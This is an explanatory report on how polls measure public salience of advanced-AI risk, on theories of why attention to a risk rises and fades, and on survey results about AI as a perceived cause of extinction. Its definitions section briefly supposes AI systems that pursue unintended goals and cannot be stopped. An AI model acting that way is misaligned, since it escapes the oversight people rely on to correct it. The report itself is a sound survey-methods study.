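# Public attention to the risks of advanced AI: who notices, how single events change it, and which messages work

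## What public salience is and how surveys measure it

Public salience is the prominence of an issue in people's minds. An issue is salient to someone who brings it up unprompted, or who puts it near the top when a pollster asks what matters most. Salience is also relative, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their field, because people have limited time and attention, so an issue that gains some takes it from others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, argues that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions shape government policy on it more than any popular mandate does.

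The risk from advanced AI is that highly capable systems cause a catastrophe, either because people use them to do harm or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended and nobody can stop them. The most extreme form is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Immediate harms are those already happening or likely to happen soon, such as job loss, misinformation, bias and harm to children.

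Poll readers need to distinguish concern about harms such as misinformation from concern about human extinction, because the public reacts to them very differently. When the polling company YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, 84% were very or somewhat concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race. A question about "AI" that names no harm combines these concerns. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), for example, the main question is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, and people worried about their jobs would give the same answer as people worried about extinction.

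### Five things a poll can measure

Awareness means having heard the idea that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whether or not one believes it. Surveys usually ask a much broader question. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), for example, asks "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" In February 2026, 48% of US adults answered "a lot", up from 26% in December 2022. Pew dropped an opening sentence that defined AI from the 2026 version, so that year's figure is not fully comparable with earlier ones. Many people may have heard a lot about ChatGPT without hearing that AI could cause human extinction. A stricter question would be "Have you heard anyone warn that AI could cause a catastrophe?"

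Concern is the worry a person reports when a question names the risk. For example, YouGov asks people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race".

Judged likelihood is how probable a person thinks an outcome is. Surveys measure it with questions such as "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction within the next 50 years?" A higher estimate doesn't always come with more concern, and someone who puts the chance at 5% may worry about it more than someone who puts it at 50%.

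An issue's rank among other issues comes closest to measuring salience itself. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, from Washington University in St. Louis, uses an open question: "What do you think is the single most important problem facing the country?" Respondents answer in their own words, so they have to think of AI themselves. Other pollsters offer a list, which reminds respondents of the issues on it.

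Even the open question doesn't measure importance directly. In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, Wlezien (2003) pointed out that it combines two quantities: the importance a person attaches to an issue (*I*), and the degree to which the issue is a problem (*P*), meaning the gap between what the person wants and how things are. The "most important problem" is the issue with the largest product, *I* × *P*. Someone may care a great deal about peace and never mention it in peacetime, and AI could slip down the ranking merely because prices rose. Using Gallup polls from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that people did name the economy more often when it weakened. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" hardly helps. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found the two sets of answers strikingly similar and concluded that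 an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". The difficulty is arguably worse for a future catastrophe, because on an ordinary day its *P* is close to zero for most people. A low rank therefore need not mean that they think extinction is unimportant.

The last measure is willingness to act. A pollster might ask, "Would you write to your representative about AI?" or "Would you vote against a candidate over it?", but researchers seldom ask such questions. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies and found that 88% of the questions concerned what people know or believe, 7% what they do and 4% what they feel. Support for a policy is no substitute, because respondents can express it without being willing to do anything more. For example, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*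 (2026), 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development.

The same person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

### Two polls of April 2023

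In the spring of 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of certain large AI systems. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults its extinction question; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. Eleven days later, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran its own poll, partly to see whether different wording would change YouGov's results. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the poll's estimates, which are based on 2,444 adults.

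| Pollster | What the question was about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Elsey and Moss | Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects | 72% little or not at all; 28% a fair amount or more |
| Elsey and Moss | AI causing extinction within 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more |
| Elsey and Moss | AI causing extinction within 10 years | 9% moderately likely or more |
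| Elsey and Moss | Single likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% AI; 42% nuclear war |

All the Rethink Priorities figures come from the same people on the same day, so the share who appear troubled by AI falls from 28% to 4% because of how the survey measured concern, not because anyone changed their mind.

Elsey and Moss objected that people could interpret YouGov's question in at least three ways: as being about how likely extinction by AI is, how bad it would be, or how anxious it makes them. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but would be terrible might well answer "very concerned". Elsey and Moss therefore asked separately about daily worry and about the likelihood of extinction within a set period.

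Some people had also complained about the question order. On April 3 the extinction question came after one about the pause, which quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran the poll again from April 7 to 11, with 1,000 adult citizens. This time it asked first about human extinction in general, then about AI alongside eight other possible causes, and left the pause until afterwards. It did not put the concern question to the 10% who had called extinction by AI impossible. The share who were concerned was again 46%.

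That answers the complaint about question order but not the one about ambiguity, and some of the rerun's results support the critics. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. Before the survey mentioned any cause, 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all. More were concerned about AI ending it, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, since extinction by AI is one kind of extinction. YouGov concluded that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

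Still, the question has some merit. It gives steady results, and respondents distinguished between threats. Concern was 66% each for nuclear weapons and world war, 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change, 46% for AI and 25% for aliens. Even if the wording inflates all of these figures, their order is informative, and AI ranked fifth of nine.

The Rethink Priorities questions have weaknesses too. The 72% is not directly comparable to YouGov's 46%, because it refers to AI's negative effects in general, not extinction. Elsey and Moss also had no figures for how much people worry about other issues in daily life, and people might worry no more about nuclear war. The 4% comes from a forced choice, so it leaves out people who would put AI a close second. In YouGov's rerun, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity, double the 22% in the table, but YouGov set no time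 limit and used a different scale. Elsey and Moss offered "slightly likely" below "moderately likely", and some people who chose "slightly likely" might have chosen YouGov's "somewhat likely".

Surveys suggest that in April 2023 nearly half of Americans would express concern about extinction by AI if a pollster raised it, about a fifth thought it was a real possibility within 50 years, and far fewer thought about it from day to day.

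Wording can change results by more than this. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI. Three months later, Elsey and Moss estimated 48%. They could not say for certain why the results differed, but Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may make people imagine something hostile, and the two polls offered different answer options. Small changes in a verb can also make polls hard to compare. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The difference between 46% and 73% is not a trend, because this wording sets a much lower bar than "will cause the end of the human race".

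### Sampling error and who answers

Even a perfectly worded question goes to a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different answer. Take Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults. If half of them answer yes, and the pollster drew them purely at random, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,320) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

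Samples never match the population exactly, so pollsters give more weight to underrepresented groups, which makes the estimates less precise. Annenberg reports a "design effect", the measure of this loss of precision, of 1.67. The margin of error grows by the square root of that, about 1.29, to roughly 3.5 points, so a reported 50% is compatible with anything from 46.5% to 53.5%. The margin is larger for small groups. By the same calculation, it is nearly 9 points for the 213 respondents under 30.

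The margin of error accounts only for chance in who is selected from the pool, not for who was in the pool. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* defines a probability-based panel as one whose members the pollster recruited by random sampling from a list covering most of the population, usually of home addresses or telephone numbers. Members of an opt-in panel volunteered, often after seeing an advertisement. In the summer of 2021, researchers gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each kind, 29,937 people in total, and found that the opt-in samples were about half as accurate (Pew Research Center, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*).

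Some people click through opt-in surveys just to collect the reward. WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station, recounts a 2022 Pew experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share is approximately zero. Such answers could also distort surveys about AI. In YouGov's rerun, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. Insincere answers may explain some of that gap, though YouGov found no age gap on nuclear weapons, where one would expect the same effect. Screening out insincere respondents is hard. Pew tested three methods for *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), and checking respondents against voter files increased the error because it removed genuine respondents.

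Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, dispute the ranking of the two kinds of sample, arguing that random recruitment no longer guarantees an accurate survey. They have an interest in the matter because they work for Verasight, a firm that runs surveys with both kinds of sample. Most research on AI opinion does not use probability samples. Among 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had the information, 18% used them, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

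Both polls of April 2023 used volunteers. YouGov matched its panel members to a random sample from a census survey. Elsey and Moss recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They then used a statistical model to predict answers for every combination of age, sex, race, income, education, party and place, and weighted each prediction by that combination's share of the US population. This corrects for having too many young graduates in the sample, for example, but not for any differences between young graduates on Prolific and other young graduates. Elsey and Moss acknowledge that no method corrects for every bias of this sort.

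### Four designs

The Rethink Priorities poll was a single survey, so it measured a level on one date but not change over time. In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample the same question each time. YouGov has done this with its extinction question (43% were concerned in November 2023). Rethink Priorities (2025) did it with daily worry about AI, and estimated that an adult in early 2025 had a 59% chance of reporting more worry than an adult in April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. The increase is modest but reliable. The design cannot show whose worry rose or why.

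A before-and-after survey measures opinion on either side of an event or a period, ideally by interviewing the same people twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both early and mid-2026. Opposition to new data centers near respondents' homes rose by 11.8 points between the two full samples, with a 95% range from 6.9 to 16.6. When each person's answer was compared with their own answer four months earlier, the rise was 12.5 points, with a narrower range from 9.0 to 16.1. Interviewing the same people twice also reveals individual changes that don't show up in the totals. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI barely changed, from 78% to 76%, but the correlation between individuals' two answers was only 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept their relative position. Presumably some of those people had heard more or less about AI in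 the meantime, and some were just answering loosely. A before-and-after survey also does not establish a cause, since anything else that happened between the two interviews could explain the change.

To study what causes opinions to change, researchers use survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different texts. YouGov included one in its April rerun, using three versions of the question on pausing AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments given, 61% with the letter's arguments, and 60% when the critics' reply was added. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but each version went to only about 330 people. With groups that small, only a difference of nearly 8 points or more can be distinguished from chance, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Elsey and Moss, who used more neutral wording and offered a neutral answer, found 51% support.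 Survey experiments also measure what people say moments after reading a text that a pollster gave them, and most people do not encounter warnings about AI that way.

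## Theories of who notices a risk and why attention jumps and fades

Polls can show that attention to a risk has risen or fallen, but explaining why takes a theory. The main theories came from studies of other subjects, such as space flight, election campaigns and pollution, and they lead to different expectations about AI.

### Who notices first

The knowledge-gap hypothesis is that when the media cover a subject more heavily, people of higher social status learn about it faster than everyone else, so the difference in knowledge grows. Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed it in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, using education as their indicator of status. Less educated people may still learn something, but less. Educated people read more easily, already know more about public affairs, know more people who discuss public affairs, and are more likely to seek out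 and remember such news. Newspapers, which carried most of this news at the time, also wrote mainly for educated readers.

Four polls between 1949 and 1965 asked Americans whether anyone would reach the moon. Among the college-educated, the share who thought so rose from under 20% to over 80%. Among people with only a grade-school education, it reached 38%. A newspaper strike in 1959 allowed a test of whether the gap between education groups narrows when there is less news. In a town that still had its paper, college-educated people scored 1.08 points higher than high-school graduates on an 11-question test about current events. In a nearby town a week into the strike, the difference was 0.44 points. Tichenor and colleagues called this result tentative because the towns also differed in size and wealth.

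They then ran an experiment in Minneapolis and St. Paul, in which 600 adults read science articles and recalled what they had read. Education correlated more strongly with understanding when newspapers had already covered the topic heavily. For social science articles that people read second, for example, the correlation was 0.28 for heavily covered topics and 0.12 for others. The difference was in the same direction in all four comparisons, but each group had only about 100 readers, too few to distinguish any of the differences from chance.

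If the hypothesis holds for AI, a wave of news about catastrophic risk should raise awareness most among graduates. The gap might never close, because Tichenor and colleagues observed that the media tend to drop a subject before everyone has caught up. They also suspected that television might narrow gaps, and online video could do the same. The main weakness is that the hypothesis concerns knowledge, not worry. Tichenor and colleagues could treat belief in a moon landing as knowledge because it was well founded. Nobody can judge a belief about human extinction right or wrong in that way, and a well-informed person might dismiss all the warnings they hear.

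The political scientist John Zaller modeled both hearing a message and believing it, in a 1992 book called *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A teaching summary, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, gives the steps of this "receive, accept, sample" model. People who follow an issue closely receive more messages about it. They resist messages that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. When a pollster asks for an opinion, they sample from the considerations in their heads, and recent ones come to mind most easily. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is therefore

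P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received).

Suppose one party's leaders issue a warning about AI. With invented numbers, the least attentive voters of the other party might have a 10% chance of receiving it and a 90% chance of accepting it if they do, so 9% accept it. For the most attentive, the chances might be 90% and 20%, so 18% accept it. For the moderately attentive, they might be 50% and 60%, so the warning persuades 30%, the largest share of the three groups.

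In the model described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, support for a position rises with political awareness when leaders agree on it, because attentive people hear the message and have no partisan reason to resist it. When leaders disagree, attentive people hear both sides but accept their own side's message, so opinion polarizes as awareness increases. The model implies that concern about AI won't divide by party while politicians of both parties say similar things, or nothing. If one party's leaders adopted the warnings and the other's mocked them, a partisan gap should open, widest among people who follow politics closely.

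Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, supported this with a 2008 survey of American voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 89% of those who wanted to stay in Iraq did not support government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who wanted to pull out. A view on the war doesn't imply a view on climate policy, so many people seem to have taken both opinions from the same leaders. Zaller conceded that they might instead have reasoned from shared values.

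Zaller also thought that the 1992 book had neglected opinions that leaders can't easily shape, such as fear of communism and hatred of taxes. Unease about machines that outthink people could be another. Zaller cited the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that voters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when voting. So even a wide partisan gap on AI might matter little in an election.

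### Why attention jumps

Agenda-setting is the idea that the media influence which issues people consider important, whatever they think about those issues. McCombs and Shaw tested it during the 1968 presidential campaign (*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*). They asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and measured how prominently nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts covered each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.967). Voters' priorities usually matched the news as a whole better than they matched news about their preferred party, which counts against the idea that people had simply noticed what their own side was saying.

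On this account, the share of people who name AI as a top problem should follow the volume of news about it, and could rise without anyone becoming more afraid of AI. But McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their correlation did not prove agenda-setting. They took measurements at only one time, so editors might have been following the public's interests, or editors and the public might both have been responding to events. Their tables also list only five main issues, and a high correlation is much easier to get with five issues than with fifty.

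Agenda-setting doesn't explain why coverage surges. Often the cause is a focusing event, a sudden and widely reported event that draws public and political attention to a problem. Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that such events seldom put an issue on the political agenda by themselves and usually reinforce a worry that officials already have. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event more strictly, as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. Birkland found that the political consequences depended heavily on whether organized groups were ready to use the event.

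An AI accident with identifiable victims would fit this definition well. An open letter from scientists fits less well, because it may reveal a possible harm without showing an example. The theory is hard to test in hindsight, because people remember the accidents that changed politics and forget the ones that didn't. A fair test has to start with a list of all similar events, which is why Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events.

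Psychologists have a different explanation for why one event can change how people see a risk. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. They asked 152 people about five consonants, including K, that appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Of the 152, 105 thought most of these consonants were more common as the first letter, presumably because it is easier to think of words that begin with K than words that have K third. News of a disaster makes similar disasters easier to imagine, so people should judge them more likely right after the news and less likely as the memory fades.

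*Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) explains why people who have lived with a risk may react differently from people who have read about it. In one experiment, participants could draw from a deck in which every card paid $9, or from one in which 90% of the cards paid $10 and the rest nothing. When pie charts showed these proportions, 72% chose the certain $9, but only 24% did when they learned about the decks by drawing cards. People who learn from experience give recent outcomes the most weight, and a rare bad outcome usually hasn't happened recently. They would therefore be expected to worry too little about rare disasters most of the time and too much right after one.

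Both ideas are hard to apply to human extinction, which nobody has experienced. People may think instead of films about hostile robots. These films have been familiar for decades, so the threat may already come to mind easily. If so, one more news story should change little.

Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) tried to combine psychology with the study of the media and institutions in a framework they called the social amplification of risk. Scientists, journalists, officials, activists and friends all pass on information about a hazard, and each can make it seem larger or smaller. The public reaction then has effects of its own, such as lawsuits, new rules and lost sales, which may spread far beyond the people the hazard affected. A minor AI incident could thus have large and lasting consequences. The framework also allows for "attenuation", in which people play down a serious hazard,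 but it has no firm rule for predicting whether amplification or attenuation will occur, so it can fit almost any result. The sociologist Alan Mazur made a narrower claim that data could refute. He held that public opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting (as reported in the Los Angeles Times, 1994).

### Why attention fades

The best-known account of fading is by the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that attention to many domestic problems goes through an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

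1. A bad situation exists, and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. A dramatic event or something else alarms the public. People are also enthusiastic, because they believe that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realize that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices, partly because many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
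4. Some people become discouraged, others avoid a subject that makes them feel threatened, and others get bored. Meanwhile a newer issue is usually reaching the second stage.
5. The issue receives little attention, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programs set up at the height of interest usually survive, and average attention stays higher than it was before the cycle began.

Downs thought three characteristics make a problem likely to go through the cycle: most people don't suffer from it directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and it isn't exciting or has stopped being so. Catastrophic AI risk clearly has the first, since the catastrophe hasn't happened. It also has the second, because many people use AI and some companies make a great deal of money from it. The third is doubtful. Smog in 1972 looked much the same from one year to the next, whereas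 new AI models keep appearing that can do things earlier ones couldn't, and each could restart the cycle.

Downs did not say how long interest lasts, so his theory is hard to refute: it fits interest that fades in a month as well as interest that fades in ten years. The claim about institutions is easier to check. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with changes in US federal organizations and found that organizational activity peaked with public concern or just after it. A brief period of alarm about AI could therefore produce an agency that outlasts the alarm.

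In Downs's fourth stage, issues compete for attention. Weber made the stronger claim that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. The evidence included a study in which Argentine farmers rated their worries in two imaginary growing seasons, the second with a forecast of bad weather. In the second season, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, even though the political situation was the same. But because that season came second, the farmers might have just been less interested in politics by then.

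The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, their view of how serious climate change was did not change significantly, and on the fourth it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Over a similar period, the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues, in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), likewise found that as people in the United States, Italy and China became more worried about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

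Neither study is decisive. Climate protests and Australian wildfires were in the news between the two British surveys and may have offset some of the pandemic's effect. Evensen and colleagues also asked how serious climate change was, which isn't quite the same as asking how worried people felt. Still, the results suggest that people's attention is more limited than their capacity for worry. If that holds for AI, a war or a recession could push it down the list of important problems without making people less concerned about it.

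According to Weber, worry can also fade once people act on it. They often do one thing about a danger and then stop, because doing something relieves the worry. Farmers concerned about global warming in the early 1990s, for example, tended to change their farming methods, change how they priced their crops or lobby the government, but rarely did more than one of these. Passing a single AI law, or even signing a petition, might have the same effect.

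### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It is a useful comparison because pollsters had been asking about nuclear power for years, and because the accident frightened people without any apparent harm to their health. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* drew on more than forty polls from the following months. The polling firm Harris repeatedly asked whether people favored or opposed building more nuclear plants:

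| When Harris asked | Lead of supporters over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Within five months, support had regained most of its lead over opposition. A presidential commission's report on the accident then reduced the lead again, without any new accident. Nine months after the meltdown, about half of the original effect remained. The lead exaggerates how many people changed their minds, because each person who switches sides changes it by two. Opposition was only 7 points higher in January 1980 than before the accident.

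Some of the shift had begun before the accident. Supporters had once outnumbered opponents three to one, but by October 1978 the ratio was two to one, and 56% opposed having a plant in their own community. Another pollster repeated the question about a local plant shortly after the accident and got almost the same result. Most people also still considered nuclear plants safe, with 67% calling them very or somewhat safe in the week after the accident, compared with 64% in October 1978.

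Asking people directly how an event affected them can overstate its lasting effect. According to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% of respondents in one poll said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, six times the lasting rise in opposition. Some of them had presumably opposed it already, and others may have changed their minds only briefly.

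The accident's effect over the following decades is much harder to determine. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that a researcher named Rosa analyzed 26 years of polls and found that opinion was fairly evenly divided after Three Mile Island and that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s. Rosa linked much of that growth to the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe and thought that the far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986 had little effect. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* gives nearly the opposite account, in which people were ambivalent until Chernobyl turned a large majority against nuclear power. The accounts may disagree partly because the first is about building new plants and the second is about nuclear power in general.

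The effect of the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan is also hard to see in American polls. Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favor nuclear energy, and support peaked at 62% in 2010. Common Dreams (2016) reported the first majority against it, 54%, five years after Fukushima. Opposition had been 43% a year earlier, so the accident probably did not cause most of that rise. By March 2025, support was back at 61%, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

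### Four patterns to look for

The theories imply different patterns in a series of polls. In a spike, attention jumps after an event and then decays, as one would expect from the availability heuristic, and from agenda-setting once coverage moves on. In a lasting step, it jumps and stays at the new level, perhaps because the event created institutions that keep the issue in the news. In a steady drift, it changes at about the same rate before and after the event. A simple equation combines the three:

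y = a + b·t + s + k·(½)^(m/h)

Here *y* is the share of people who are concerned (or who name AI as a top problem), *a* is the starting level, *b* is the drift per month, and *t* is months since the first poll. The last two terms apply only after the event. In them, *s* is the lasting step, *k* is the initial size of the spike, *m* is months since the event, and *h* is the time the spike takes to halve. Downs's cycle implies a large *k* and a small positive *s*, since attention ends up somewhat higher than it began.

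One poll before an event and one after can't separate these terms. If concern has been rising by a point a month, two polls six months apart will differ by 6 points whether or not anything happened in between. The timing of the second poll also matters. A 10-point spike that halves every two months is down to 1.25 points after six months, which is less than the sampling error of most polls. After Three Mile Island, a pollster who returned in April would have found the lead almost gone, while one who waited until August would have found it 7 points smaller than before the accident. To tell the patterns apart, researchers need several polls before the event and several after, all with the same question.

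The fourth pattern is a split by party, which Zaller's model implies once political leaders disagree. This split may not show up in the overall figures. If concern about AI rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among an equal number of Republicans, the national total wouldn't change. The total can also change a lot without a split. Between 2015 and 2016, support for nuclear energy fell from 68% to 53% among Republicans and from 42% to 34% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties shrank from 26 points to 19.

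## What people say unprompted and how they rank AI among other issues

People bring up AI on their own much more often when an open question mentions human extinction than when it asks only about the country's problems.

### AI as a cause of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to inform the public about existential risk, has surveyed Americans five times since December 2022. It asks them to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk, while "technology" alone is too vague to count. Each survey had about 300 respondents. The shares below come from the group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, and the intervals are calculated from the sample sizes.

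| Survey | Named AI | Change in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 0.3 to 9.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | −2.5 to 8.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 2.7 to 15.3 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 | 2.8 to 17.2 |

For the latest change, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 points.

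The true rise between December 2025 and August 2026 could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. Chance could easily explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but it is unlikely to explain the 27-point increase over the whole period (interval 21 to 33).

The Observatory also concluded, more tentatively, that awareness is rising faster than before. The data are too sparse to show this. If the share had risen in a straight line from April 2024 to August 2026, it would have been between 28% and 29% in December 2025. The survey found 24%, but chance alone could put the result about 6 points off the line. The Observatory's author suspects that faster progress in AI and heavy news coverage of "rogue AI" in the summer of 2026 caused the latest rise. There was no survey between December and August, so the data can't show when the rise happened or what caused it.

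These intervals also require a random sample, which the Observatory didn't have. It recruited respondents through Prolific, the paid survey website that Elsey and Moss used, and reports no weighting. People who take online surveys for money probably spend more time online than most, and may hear more about AI. That would inflate every figure in the series but not necessarily the trend. A change in who uses Prolific could distort the trend. Chatbot use could too, because a respondent in 2026 can ask a chatbot for three causes of extinction and copy its answer, which may well include AI. The Observatory acknowledges that some respondents contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously, and it doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

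In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence", far behind nuclear war (55%) and climate change (34%). Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's respondents named AI, even though they had to think of it themselves. One reason may be that YouGov's respondents picked only about two causes each on average. If they had picked three in the same proportions, about 23% would have chosen AI. But a list also reminds people of AI, so the Observatory's respondents may still have been unusually attentive to it.

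Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults almost the same open question in summer 2024, also through Prolific, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and people then checked the results. An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroid strikes. The figure for AI is lower than the 15% the Observatory found in the United States a few months earlier, but the two surveys differed in weighting and coding as well as in country.

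When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes of human extinction in 2023, 17% picked AI, almost twice the share who named it unprompted a year later. Most other causes were chosen less often from the list than they were named unprompted, presumably because people picked fewer answers. Climate change, for example, got only 38% on the list. Rethink Priorities offered two explanations for why AI was different. People may not think of extinction by AI on their own but find it plausible once someone suggests it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until they see it on a list and realize it is an acceptable answer. If the second explanation is right, open questions underestimate how many people have AI in mind.

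The limit of three answers may also lead people who know about the risk from AI to leave it out because they consider other risks more likely. A reader raised this objection when the Existential Risk Observatory published its December 2025 result. The author agreed but doubted that it mattered much, thinking that very few people have three other serious worries about extinction. The British survey suggests that it could matter more, since the great majority of respondents listed three causes. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, and Rethink Priorities suggested that this might be because they seldom named climate change, which left room for another answer. YouGov's American list shows a similar pattern. Only 12% of Republicans picked climate change, compared with 56% of Democrats, and slightly more Republicans picked AI (18% against 12%), though that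 gap is within sampling error.

People can be aware of the risk from AI without naming it in response to an open-ended question. Someone who writes "robots" may be thinking of a film and may never have heard a scientist's warning. The question also measures only which dangers come to mind when a researcher has just asked people to think about human extinction, which most people rarely do.

### AI against other issues

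A ranking of national issues is a harder test, because AI has to compete with prices, health care and war. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and asked about both extinction and priorities. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, reported that a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. Subtracting them from the totals gives the full breakdown:

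| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two issues (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). The published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or zero. Either way, expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter treats it as a priority. Most voters who prioritized AI didn't expect extinction, so they were presumably thinking of jobs, data centers or other immediate harms.

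The headline on Jain's report, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. They could choose only two issues, so someone whose third choice was AI would be counted the same as someone who never thinks about it.

Other polls show how much the number of issues people can name affects the results. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, asks Americans every December to name up to five problems the government should work on. Its *2026* (2025) lists the ten most common answers. In Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026), registered voters named the one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. In both polls, people answered in their own words.

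In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, AP-NORC polled 1,119 adults using questions that mentioned AI. One question asked which issues were among the most important to their vote, and *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the results. Another asked what the next Congress should treat as a high priority, and *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports the answers of registered voters.

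| Poll | What people could choose | AI | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, December 2025 | Up to five problems, own words | 13% at most | Immigration, 44% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Two issues | 6% | |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | One issue, own words | Under 4% | Cost of living, 15% |
| EconoTimes, October 2026 | Any number of issues important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
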